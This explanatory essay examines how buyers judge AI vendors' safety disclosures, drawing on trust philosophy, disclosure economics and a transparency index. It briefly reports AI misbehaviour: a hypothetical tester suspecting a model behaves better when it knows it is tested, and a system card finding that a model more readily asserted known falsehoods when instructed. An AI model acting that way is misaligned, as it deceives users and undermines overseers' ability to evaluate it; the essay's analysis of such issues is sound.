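# Transparency and trust in AI: how businesses, governments and the public assess vendors' safety claims

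## Trust, transparency and the documents AI vendors publish

Vendor transparency in artificial intelligence is a company's disclosure of how it builds, tests, limits and governs its AI. Much of this information is published in documents such as "model cards" and "safety frameworks". Many companies, officials and researchers hold that these documents make people trust AI products and help buyers choose between them. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM's research arm, was an early argument for this view. It argued that people trust car brakes and autopilots because of testing, standards and experience, but that AI suppliers had no comparable way to communicate what they had done about safety. The IBM group thought this gap was holding back adoption.

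That statement makes several claims, which are easy to confuse because the word "trust" is vague.

### Trusting and merely relying

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. In short, trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something one cannot fully check, when one could come to harm. Reliance means acting on a system's output or a vendor's word, whatever one's attitude towards it.

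The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance. To trust someone is to depend on their good will, while mere reliance can rest on their habits, fear or self-interest. In one of her examples, someone has poisoned food in a local shop, and customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there. They may rely on other people's fear of the new security guards, though they no longer trust those people. They may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profits and also trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed. A person who is merely relied on can disappoint others without letting them down, as Kant would have done if he had slept in one morning, since his neighbours used his regular habits as a clock.

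According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Some don't accept that it is good will, because people arguably trust strangers without presuming any good will, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim.

A business buying software probably counts on the vendor's fear of lawsuits and its wish for a renewed contract, which Baier would call reliance rather than trust. The broader definition, willingness to depend, also counts this as trust. Baier's distinction still matters for interpreting evidence, because usage figures measure reliance. An employee whose office has bought an AI tool may use it all day without trusting the tool or the company that makes it.

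Trust in a product is also distinct from trust in its maker. Software has no good will, and *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses "trust" in a system only for cases where users attribute something like intent to it; other cases would count as reliance. A company, unlike software, can lie or break a promise. A buyer might find in its own trials that a system answers well and still doubt what the company does with the data. The reverse also happens. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a buyer who accepts published test results is taking the maker's word for the quality of the product.

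### When trust is warranted

Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted. It means actually being competent, honest and dependable in the matter at hand. An AI system can be trustworthy for summarising a letter but unreliable at arithmetic. Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone discussing trust in AI should state the "contract", meaning the particular behaviour that the user expects.

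Warranted trust, or calibrated trust, is trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues give it a causal test, which is whether a user's trust would fall if someone made the system worse. In their example, a company with a large budget may produce both a polished interface and a good model, so the two often go together. But a user who trusts the system because of its interface would go on trusting it if its predictions got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even when the model is good. Researchers can run the test as an experiment by measuring users' trust, secretly making the model worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

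The same demanding test applies to safety documents. If a long technical report reassures a buyer, and would have reassured them just as much if its results had been worse, it has gained the buyer's trust in the same way the interface did.

A rise in trust does not by itself show that a disclosure has succeeded. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them not to use it. A good disclosure should make users distrust a system that cannot do what they expect.

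Buyers cannot fully control whether their trust is well placed. The Stanford entry distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in a trustworthy party. A careful buyer's trust can be justified without being well-grounded if the evidence was good but the vendor failed anyway.

### Explaining an output and disclosing a test

Explainability is how well a user can understand why a system gave a particular output. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, an explanation might show that the applicant's income drove the result. Vendor transparency is how openly a vendor discloses what it trained the software on, how it tested it and which faults it found. A vendor can be open about its testing and still sell a system whose individual outputs nobody can explain.

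Jacovi and colleagues describe two kinds of warranted trust, which they call intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from following the system's reasoning and finding that it agrees with one's own idea of sound reasoning, as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from outward evidence, such as the doctor's record of correct diagnoses. For AI, that evidence comes from test sets, performance in use or expert opinion, so extrinsic trust amounts to trust in the evaluation's methods and data. Vendors' documents mostly offer this kind of evidence. A reader of a test score therefore has to ask whether the test resembled real use and whether the people who ran it had reasons to want a good result.

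Much of the research on "transparency" in AI studies explanations, so its findings do not automatically apply to safety documents. In *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of work on human-AI teams, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) warned against treating transparency as explainability alone. They suggested that information about a system's performance and confidence may be more useful to users than explanations.

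### Four kinds of document

A model card is a developer's document on a single model, covering its intended uses, test results and known limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by people at Google, proposed the format after researchers had shown that commercial face-recognition systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Those errors had come to light only once the systems were in use. The paper recommended one or two pages in nine sections, with results broken down by group, so that prospective users could compare models before choosing one. One of its two sample cards covered a classifier of "toxic" comments, whose first version had performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

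A supplier factsheet describes a finished service, including its purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. The IBM group posted its proposal in August 2018, two months before the model-card paper, and both ideas entered wider discussion in 2019. The group based the factsheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document used in telecommunications and transport in which a supplier gives assurance that a product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. A coalition of American state and local governments has since adopted the name for its own AI FactSheet, which vendors fill in.

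Both groups recognised that vendors might not describe their own systems fairly. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the accuracy of a model card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they allowed developers to say little about proprietary training data. Arnold and colleagues argued that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions, since they might pick flattering ones. They hoped that precise standards would let customers repeat the tests and avoid the cost of outside testing.

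System cards grew out of the same idea and are now far longer. A system card covers a model, or a product built from it, along with its safeguards and the developer's assessment of its dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and reports evaluations in seven areas, from help with biological weapons to the welfare of the model itself. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. One paragraph covers the sources of the training data. The card also contains safety claims, meaning statements that a product or a company's conduct keeps some risk below some level. These claims can become less favourable over time, as when Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

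The fourth document, the safety framework, consists mainly of promises. The developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for, what level of ability would trigger stronger protections, and often when it would halt a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model-evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' frameworks, the earliest from September 2023. Frameworks began as voluntary policies, but California now requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish one and comply with it. Readers can judge a framework only by watching whether the company keeps to it, so it mainly affects trust in the company.

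### A city buys a chatbot

A city office that wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about permits, fees and rent assistance might buy one from a small software company. That company pays a large AI developer for access to a language model and adds its own instructions, a search tool and the city's documents. In this example, the large firm is the developer, the small firm is the vendor and the city is the deployer. In other cases, one firm may play all three roles.

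The arrangement is ordinary. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, note that governments buy most of their AI systems from private vendors, and they cite an earlier study in which researchers sent open-records requests to forty-two American agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic facts about their own systems, such as the data used in training. In the chatbot's case, knowledge would probably divide like this:

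| Party | Likely to know | Unlikely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, full results of its own tests, known faults of the model | What the city uses the model for |
| Vendor | Its instructions to the model, its own trials, other customers' complaints | Training data, the developer's unpublished results |
| City office | Local rules, who the residents are, what a wrong answer would cost them | How thoroughly either company tested |
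| Resident | Their own circumstances and the answer they received | Which model produced it, and often whether it is right |

Economists call it information asymmetry when a seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer can find out. Here the asymmetry occurs twice, because the vendor also bought from another seller and has limited knowledge of what it bought.

European rules address part of this. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits developers who sign it to informing "downstream providers", the firms that build a model into their own systems. The accompanying *Model Documentation Form* marks which facts go to those firms routinely and which go only to regulators who ask. The chatbot vendor would count as a downstream provider. The city, which buys the finished product, is neither a downstream provider nor a regulator, so it depends on what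 the vendor passes on.

Even a perfect system card would not give the city all the information it needs. As the IBM group pointed out, a service may combine several models, and safe components can form an unsafe system. Even if the developer tested its model carefully, the service could quote the wrong fees because the vendor loaded last year's fee schedule.

### Five steps from disclosure to trust

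For published documents to produce trust that is worth having, and better purchases with it, five things have to happen:

1. The vendor discloses what matters for the decision.
2. The disclosure is true, and outsiders can check it.
3. The audience reads it and understands it.
4. Beliefs and choices change accordingly.
5. Vendors gain from disclosing well and lose from disclosing badly.

The list has a precedent in research on older disclosure rules, such as those for calorie counts on menus and star ratings for car safety. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) found that such rules work through a demanding "action cycle" in which consumers must notice the information, understand it and use it in choosing, and companies must then notice the changed choices and respond. Those rules rest on government mandates and standard formats, but AI companies write many of their documents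 voluntarily and in their own formats, so the list needs a separate step for truth and checking.

Each step can fail while the others hold. The developer in the city example may publish at length on biological weapons when the office needs to know how often the chatbot misstates who qualifies for rent assistance. Checking may be impossible even when nobody has lied. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review of an earlier card, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest test results because these depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic does not offer to the public. It found similar practices at other leading developers. It also judged that the card reported some declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. This is a problem for the third step, because a busy official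 reading the summary could easily have missed them.

Even if the official reads and understands every page, the office may still buy the chatbot that fits its existing contract, or the only one it can afford. If a good document does win the sale, the vendor may never learn that it did. Market pressure can also reward the wrong behavior, although some argue that it is enough on its own to reward honest disclosure. Weil and colleagues cite hospitals that must publish only some measures of patient safety, and that may respond by turning away high-risk patients or letting unreported risks grow.

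Disclosure can work even if some steps in this chain don't happen. Some chemical companies, once they had to disclose toxic pollution, cut it before the public or the press had reacted. An AI developer that knows it must publish a test result might likewise fix any fault the test reveals before publishing, and the city would get a better chatbot even if no one in the office opened the document.

Three questions about disclosure need separate evidence: whether it raises trust, whether it makes trust better founded, and whether it changes what people buy. A glossy report that nobody checks could raise trust without doing the other two. If a vendor told a city office that its chatbot got one in ten rent-assistance questions wrong, the office would probably trust the chatbot less, but its trust would be better founded. It might still buy the chatbot and send those questions to a human.

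## Why disclosure should lead buyers to trust, and the objections

Economists, starting with the example of used cars, have worked out when sellers gain by telling buyers the truth about a product. The belief that safety documents help good AI vendors depends on this reasoning.

### How hidden quality drives out good sellers

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considered a market in which owners know whether their cars are any good but buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"). All cars therefore sell at one price, which reflects their average quality. The owner of a good car would get less than it is worth, so may keep it. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, called the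 article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

In Akerlof's numerical example, nobody sells a car. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the average car on offer is still worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer.

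The same thing could happen to AI vendors. Suppose five vendors sell products worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to a buyer, depending on how safe they are, and each product costs its vendor four-fifths of that value to provide. Buyers cannot tell the products apart, so they offer the average value, 60. The two best vendors leave because their costs are 80 and 64. The average falls to 40, and the vendor whose product is worth 60 leaves because its costs are 48. Buyers now offer 30, and the vendor whose product is worth 40 leaves because its costs are 32. Only the worst vendor remains, although buyers who knew how safe each product was would have paid all five vendors more than their costs.

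A real vendor might stay in the market and cut its spending on safety. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge by an average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the whole group of sellers. A company that tests its chatbot carefully improves the reputation of chatbots in general, but it alone pays for the testing.

Akerlof described several institutions that counteract the problem of hidden quality. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again, and licences certify a minimum level of skill. AI buyers already have some protection, since the large developers have brands to protect and a free trial quickly shows how well a chatbot writes. The problem is more serious for things a trial is unlikely to show, such as rare failures or what the company does with customers' data.

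### Why good sellers should speak up

In Akerlof's market, sellers cannot prove what they know. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each concluded that if sellers could prove what they know, they would reveal everything. Lecture notes from MIT describe this result as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's.

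Take the same five vendors, leaving aside what their products cost to provide. Each can now publish proof of its quality free of charge, and none can lie. Buyers pay a vendor that discloses what its product is worth, and pay silent vendors the average quality of the silent. While all five are silent, each gets 60. The vendor at 100 can do better by disclosing, and once it has done so the average of the other four is only 50. That gives the vendor at 80 a reason to disclose, and so on down:

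| Quality of the vendor deciding | Price if silent | Price if it discloses | Gain from disclosing | Gain if disclosing costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 25 |
| 80 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 15 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 10 | −5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −15 |

Economists call this process unravelling. The vendor at 20 does no better by staying silent than by disclosing, because buyers can work out that the only silent vendor is the worst.

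The last column shows what happens if disclosure costs 15, perhaps because the vendor has to pay for tests. The top three vendors still disclose. The vendor at 40 would have only 25 left after paying for disclosure, so it stays silent and gets 30, the average of 40 and 20. Buyers then can't tell this mediocre vendor from the bad one at 20. If disclosure cost more than 40, even the best vendor would have no reason to disclose first.

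Buyers' average opinion of the five vendors is 60 before anyone discloses and 60 after all of them have. Disclosure moves trust from the worse vendors to the better ones but doesn't raise the total. Milgrom's proof uses the general rule that a rational person cannot expect new information to move their opinion up or down on average. So if publishing safety documents raised trust in every AI vendor at once, either buyers were too pessimistic beforehand or the documents are misleading them. Disclosure may still increase sales, because better vendors that would have left Akerlof's market can stay in this one.

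The result holds even without competition or vendors moving in turn. In one of Grossman's examples, a single seller has boxes that may each hold up to 100 apples. If the seller leaves the label blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the seller writes "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Milgrom notes that a buyer who is told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that the product doesn't exceed the standard by much. By this reasoning, a vendor that advertises "over 90% accuracy" has a product that is about 90% accurate.

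### Four conditions

The result holds only if buyers can verify what sellers disclose, disclosure costs little, everyone ranks products on the same scale, and buyers assume the worst when a seller stays silent. AI vendors' safety documents meet these conditions unevenly.

Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone with scales can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Nobody can check the doctor's claim, partly because it doesn't specify what "best" means. An AI vendor's claim to have released its "safest model yet" has the same defect. A test score is easier to check, like the diamond's weight, but only if outsiders can run the test.

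Disclosure takes the reader's time as well as the vendor's. Grossman's doctor could describe a real contribution to ulcer research, but the patient might need four years of medical school to follow it. Milgrom modelled a milder version of this problem, in which the seller has many facts and the buyer can take in only a few. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. If a vendor has forty test results and a city official has time for five, the official should expect to see the best five. Publishing all forty in a 200-page document may not help much if the vendor also writes the summary.

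The common scale may be the hardest condition to meet. Grossman assumes that all buyers want the same things and so agree on which product is better. But a chatbot that refuses every question about medicines might suit a city's permit office and be useless to a pharmacy. If vendors report different tests, or run the same test under different conditions, a buyer cannot rank them on one scale, and no vendor can be sure that a good result will win it business.

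The last condition also requires buyers to know when the vendor is withholding information. In Milgrom's basic model, they can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". An AI developer that publishes no result for some danger may have had a bad result, or may never have run the test. Buyers who can't tell which will pay a price between what they would pay in each case, so a vendor with a bad result can gain by withholding it. A buyer new to the field may not notice that a result is missing.

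### Do people distrust silence enough?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another player, the receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders could not lie about the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. If the theory is right, every sender with a number above 1 should show it, and a receiver who is shown nothing should guess 1.

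The senders showed high numbers but withheld low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high when shown nothing. The receivers' guesses fitted the beliefs they reported to the experimenters, so carelessness in choosing a guess does not seem to explain the result. Senders who expected receivers to guess high when shown nothing were more likely to withhold, and on average their expectations were accurate.

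Buyers who are even slightly too trusting can stop unravelling. If buyers in the five-vendor example kept paying 60 to any silent vendor, the vendors at 20 and 40 would stay silent, and buyers would overpay them by 30 on average.

Jin and colleagues found that players were not suspicious enough when they did not get repeated feedback. Buyers of AI are probably worse placed than the players in some ways. A city that buys a chatbot every few years gets little practice, and it may never learn what the vendor left out. The players also knew that the sender had a number, while a buyer may not know whether the vendor has a test result. But a company's security team reviews vendors for a living and may treat a blank answer as a bad sign. The policy lesson in a VoxEU column is to help customers understand "the sound of silence". For AI, that could mean a standard list of tests, so that buyers can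 easily see which results are missing.

### Signals, warranties and cheap talk

Sellers who cannot prove their quality can sometimes demonstrate it by doing something that would cost a worse seller too much. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as the example. Able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. A given amount of education costs the less able workers twice as much effort and money, and in this example it does not make either group more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The education costs an able worker 0.75, which is less than the raise of 1, so able workers get it. It costs a less able worker 1.5, so less able workers do not. Employers then find that the workers they pay 2 do produce 2 and the rest produce 1, which confirms their rule.

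The signal works because the better type can acquire it more easily. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the two groups, while a requirement below 1 would be easy enough for everyone to meet. Signalling can also be wasteful. In this example, if able workers make up more than a quarter of the population, even they would be better off if nobody could signal and everyone received the average wage.

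A warranty can work in the same way. Suppose the city's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a year and the vendor agrees to pay $50 for each wrong one. A vendor whose chatbot is wrong 1% of the time expects to pay $5,000, and one whose chatbot is wrong 10% of the time expects to pay $50,000. If the warranty lets a vendor charge $30,000 more, only the better vendor will want to offer it, so the city doesn't have to understand how either company tested its product. Grossman argues that a fully compensated buyer need not care about quality and should suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. But his model assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of failure. A city would cause wrong answers itself if it supplied an out-of-date fee schedule, and the two sides would probably argue about who should pay.

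An expensive safety report is a weaker signal than it looks, because it may cost a careless company as much to write as a careful one. Economists call such spending "burning money". Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* explains that its cost, unlike that of Spence's signal, does not vary with what the sender privately knows.

Cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that nobody can check, can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something a receiver needs to know but wants a somewhat different decision. The sender reports only a broad range that contains the truth, and the report can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. Anthropic used broad ranges of this sort when it changed its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low". Buyers have some reason to believe the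 change, because a company that cared only about sales would have kept the old wording. A vendor and a city also share an interest in avoiding a public failure, so the city can reasonably believe a warning not to use the chatbot for legal advice. It has less reason to believe general praise of the product, which every vendor would offer whether or not it was true.

Typical safety claims fall into these classes roughly as follows:

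| What the vendor offers | Class | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a public test, with full settings | Verifiable disclosure | Outsiders having the access and money to repeat it |
| Score on an internal test | Close to cheap talk | Penalties for lying, and the vendor's reputation |
| Statement that a risk is "low" | Mostly cheap talk | How far the vendor's interests match the buyer's |
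| Promise to halt a release if a test shows danger | Cheap talk at first, partly checkable later | A precise trigger, and outsiders learning the test result |
| Payment for each wrong answer | Costly signal | The vendor being able to pay, and agreement on what counts as wrong |

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theoretical work assumes either that the party making a claim can withhold information but not lie, or that it can say anything without penalty. AI vendors are usually somewhere in between, since they can make a false safety claim but could face a lawsuit or a scandal. When lying carries a penalty, models predict that sellers will exaggerate by a fairly predictable amount, that experienced buyers will discount what they hear, and that naive ones will be deceived.

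### O'Neill on openness and deception

The economists assume that sellers tell the truth, or at least that buyers can allow for the exaggeration. The philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned that assumption in the Reith Lectures of 2002, a series of talks on BBC radio. Her argument against relying on transparency goes roughly like this:

1. Deception damages trust more than secrecy does.
2. Transparency removes secrecy, but people can still deceive in documents that they publish.
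3. People who know that everything they write will become public may become evasive, which makes deception more common.
4. The public then has more claims to sort through and no better way of telling which ones to believe.
5. So openness by itself will not restore trust.

The BBC's summary of the lecture, *Trust and Transparency* (2002), says she concluded that we need to reduce "deception and lies rather than secrecy". C. Thi Nguyen reports in *Transparency is Surveillance* that her examples for the third step include head teachers and employers who write bland, uninformative references. A company's lawyers might make a system card similarly uninformative.

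The best reply accepts most of this but narrows the meaning of transparency. In the unravelling example, vendors publish facts that buyers can check, in a market where nobody can lie. Grossman separates laws that require disclosure from laws against fraud, and his argument that sellers will disclose voluntarily relies on something like the second kind. O'Neill's objection therefore applies more to long, uncheckable documents than to tests that outsiders can repeat. The third step is also weaker for test results than for references. A head teacher can easily leave a pupil's faults out of a letter, but a developer that has agreed in advance to publish a particular score has less room to be evasive, although it could still choose an easy test.

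Secrecy and deception are also harder to separate than the first step implies. If a company publishes nothing about its tests, outsiders have no statement to compare with the facts when something goes wrong, whereas they could later use a false published claim as evidence against the company.

### Nguyen on explaining expert work to outsiders

Nguyen builds on O'Neill and reaches a gloomier conclusion. He examines transparency to the public about work that takes expertise to understand. Experts often act for reasons that only other experts can follow. If they must justify themselves to everyone, they can invent simpler reasons for public use, which is a kind of deception, or they can limit themselves to actions they can justify in terms the public will accept, and so stop using some of what they know. He makes a parallel argument about communities, whose members may share an understanding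 that they cannot easily explain to people without their background.

This could happen at an AI company. An experienced tester might read hundreds of a model's answers and suspect that the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. The suspicion is well founded but hard to quantify. The company's published policy mentions only numerical thresholds, and the model has passed them all. A manager who would have to defend a delay in public may find it easier to approve the release.

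Nguyen grants that transparency exposes corruption, which gives his critics their best reply. The trade-off he describes depends on how much there is to expose. An AI developer's testers work for a company that makes money when it releases a product, so outsiders have more reason to worry about biased judgements than they would with disinterested experts. Testing AI for danger is also a young field whose experts have had little chance to show that their unexplained hunches are right, so the public may lose less by asking for reasons.

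A company could also explain its reasoning to outside specialists. A specialist could hear the tester's suspicion in full, look at the same answers and tell the public whether the suspicion was justified. This avoids most of the distortion, though the public must then trust the specialist. Publishing results without the reasoning works less well, because people who know that outsiders will judge them by a number tend to work towards that number.

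*The ambivalence of transparency* (Prokopijević, 2026) makes a related complaint that transparency in practice often produces more surveillance and suspicion. Some suspicion is useful, though, because unravelling works only if buyers think badly of sellers who don't disclose.

### Does checking replace trust?

Another objection is that trust, by definition, applies only where a buyer cannot fully check a vendor's claims. A buyer who has verified them no longer has to take the vendor's word. On this view, the most effective disclosures make trust unnecessary rather than building it.

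The objection is right about any single claim. If the city has counted the wrong answers itself, it doesn't need to trust the vendor's count. The objection also fits our experience of close relationships, where constant checking can suggest that trust has gone. In *Seeing Through Transparency*, Doolan similarly doubts that telling each other everything is good for a couple. But a city doesn't have that kind of relationship with its software supplier, and a competent vendor should expect a customer to check its work.

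But no buyer checks every claim, and the results of the checks a buyer does make are evidence about the rest. Suppose a vendor makes 100 claims, of which 20 are false, and the city picks some at random to test. The chance that the vendor passes five checks is about one in three, and the chance that it passes ten is about one in ten. A vendor that passes ten checks has given the city a reason to believe its other 90 claims, and that belief is still trust, because the city hasn't verified them. The city has to choose the sample and keep it secret until the test, because otherwise the vendor can make sure that those claims are true.

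A buyer needs some things from a vendor that no one can check at the time of purchase. The vendor may switch to a different model next year, or find a fault and have to decide whether to tell its customers. Verified claims about the past make it more reasonable to depend on the vendor in such cases, but the buyer still has to depend on it.

Checking can also shift a buyer's trust from the vendor to whoever does the checking. A city office that cannot run the tests itself might pay someone who can, and it then has to judge whether that person is competent and independent of the vendor.

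## What AI vendors disclose and what they withhold

If the economists' reasoning holds for AI, the better vendors should publish whatever they can prove, and buyers should think badly of vendors that don't. The most thorough record of what AI companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other American universities have produced since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that other companies can build products on.

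### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, consists of 100 "indicators", each a question about what a company has made public. A company gets one point for each question it answers well enough. Of the 100 questions, 34 cover what went into a model (data, labour, computing power, money), 30 cover the model itself (abilities, risks, safeguards, release) and 36 cover what happens afterwards (who uses it, what the rules are, how the company handles incidents).

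The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored thirteen companies on the main model each offered in May 2025. Seven companies wrote their own reports, answering every question. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings, and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company saw its draft scores and could dispute them or publish more information, and this process raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort its staff put into the exercise.

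The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company that publishes a test for dangerous abilities gets the point whether its model passed or failed. All points count equally, so publishing an organisation chart earns as much as publishing that test. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks a piece of information and naming the firm that has it, for example when only a cloud provider knows how much energy the training used. A city office choosing a chatbot would care about perhaps a quarter of the questions.

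### The December 2025 results

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and two smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66. Among the best-known developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The totals matter less to a buyer than which facts companies chose to publish:

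| What the company made public | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use and a log of changes | 13 |
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| How it protects the model from theft | 8 |
| The level at which it would call a risk unacceptable | 7 |
| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, run before release and published with it | 4 |
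| Evidence that its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its ability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |

Almost every company reports how capable its model is, but fewer than a third report how risky it is, and hardly any give outsiders the means to check. Readers can't fully verify the capability scores either, because no company published enough to rule out that its model had seen the test questions in training. A model that has seen the questions may score highly only because it remembers the answers.

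The fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025 is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged, reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Several of the reworked questions are stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The group of companies also changed, and the four new ones averaged under 22. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the fall would be roughly half as large.

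Some of the decline is real, though, and doesn't depend on how the researchers worded their questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the research team's own summary, reports that 30% of invited companies agreed to write reports, down from 74% the year before. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

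The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, more than double the average of companies that serve both businesses and consumers. A person choosing a chatbot app has little use for a list of data sources, but Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because a firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks.

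This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is small. Amazon scored 39, slightly below Google, so the whole gap comes from three companies. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which tends to go with higher scores, while only two of the seven mixed companies did. Companies could also decline to take part, as Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere did. One that declined argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses, but the scores suggest the opposite.

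The cost of IBM's models is also relevant to its score. IBM estimated that one of its Granite 3 models cost $10 million to build, a small sum for this industry. A company that isn't competing to build the most powerful model gives away less by describing how it builds its models. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models that probably used the most.

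### What a buyer can learn from a system card

The index scored models from the first half of 2025, and a buyer in late 2026 would be reading longer documents about newer models. Anthropic scored highest of the big developers, so its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a fairly favourable example. The company has since released newer versions of both models (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card seems to follow much the same plan, judging by the section-by-section commentary in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

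Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos blocks fewer requests and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic ran some tests on Fable and others on Mythos, and it labels which one each test used. Suppose the small software company from the earlier example builds the city's chatbot on Fable 5.1. The card's main results on harmful requests come from Mythos, so they show how the city's model behaves without some of its safeguards.

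The city could still learn that, on factual questions with no reference material, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. That is a good reason to have the chatbot look up fees in the city's own documents. The city could also learn that the model was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false if its instructions told it to and the harm seemed low. The model also responded badly to one-off harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models did. Safety instructions on Anthropic's own chat site reduced that problem, but the city's vendor writes its own instructions, so the city can't assume it will get the same improvement.

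Comparing the model with its rivals is harder. Anthropic took most of its figures for other companies' models from those companies or from public leaderboards, so two scores side by side in the card may come from tests that different people ran under different conditions.

The card explains the thresholds Anthropic uses for the gravest risks. For chemical and biological weapons, the lower threshold is whether the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and Anthropic judged that it could. The higher threshold is whether the model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that it could not. An outsider can follow this reasoning but would find it hard to repeat the assessment, because whether a model can stand in for an expert is a matter of judgement.

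Numerical thresholds also leave room for judgement. In a test of whether the model could run online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. Those reasons are sensible, and a less candid company might have left the score out. But a threshold constrains a developer less than a reader might think if the developer can decide after a test whether the test counts.

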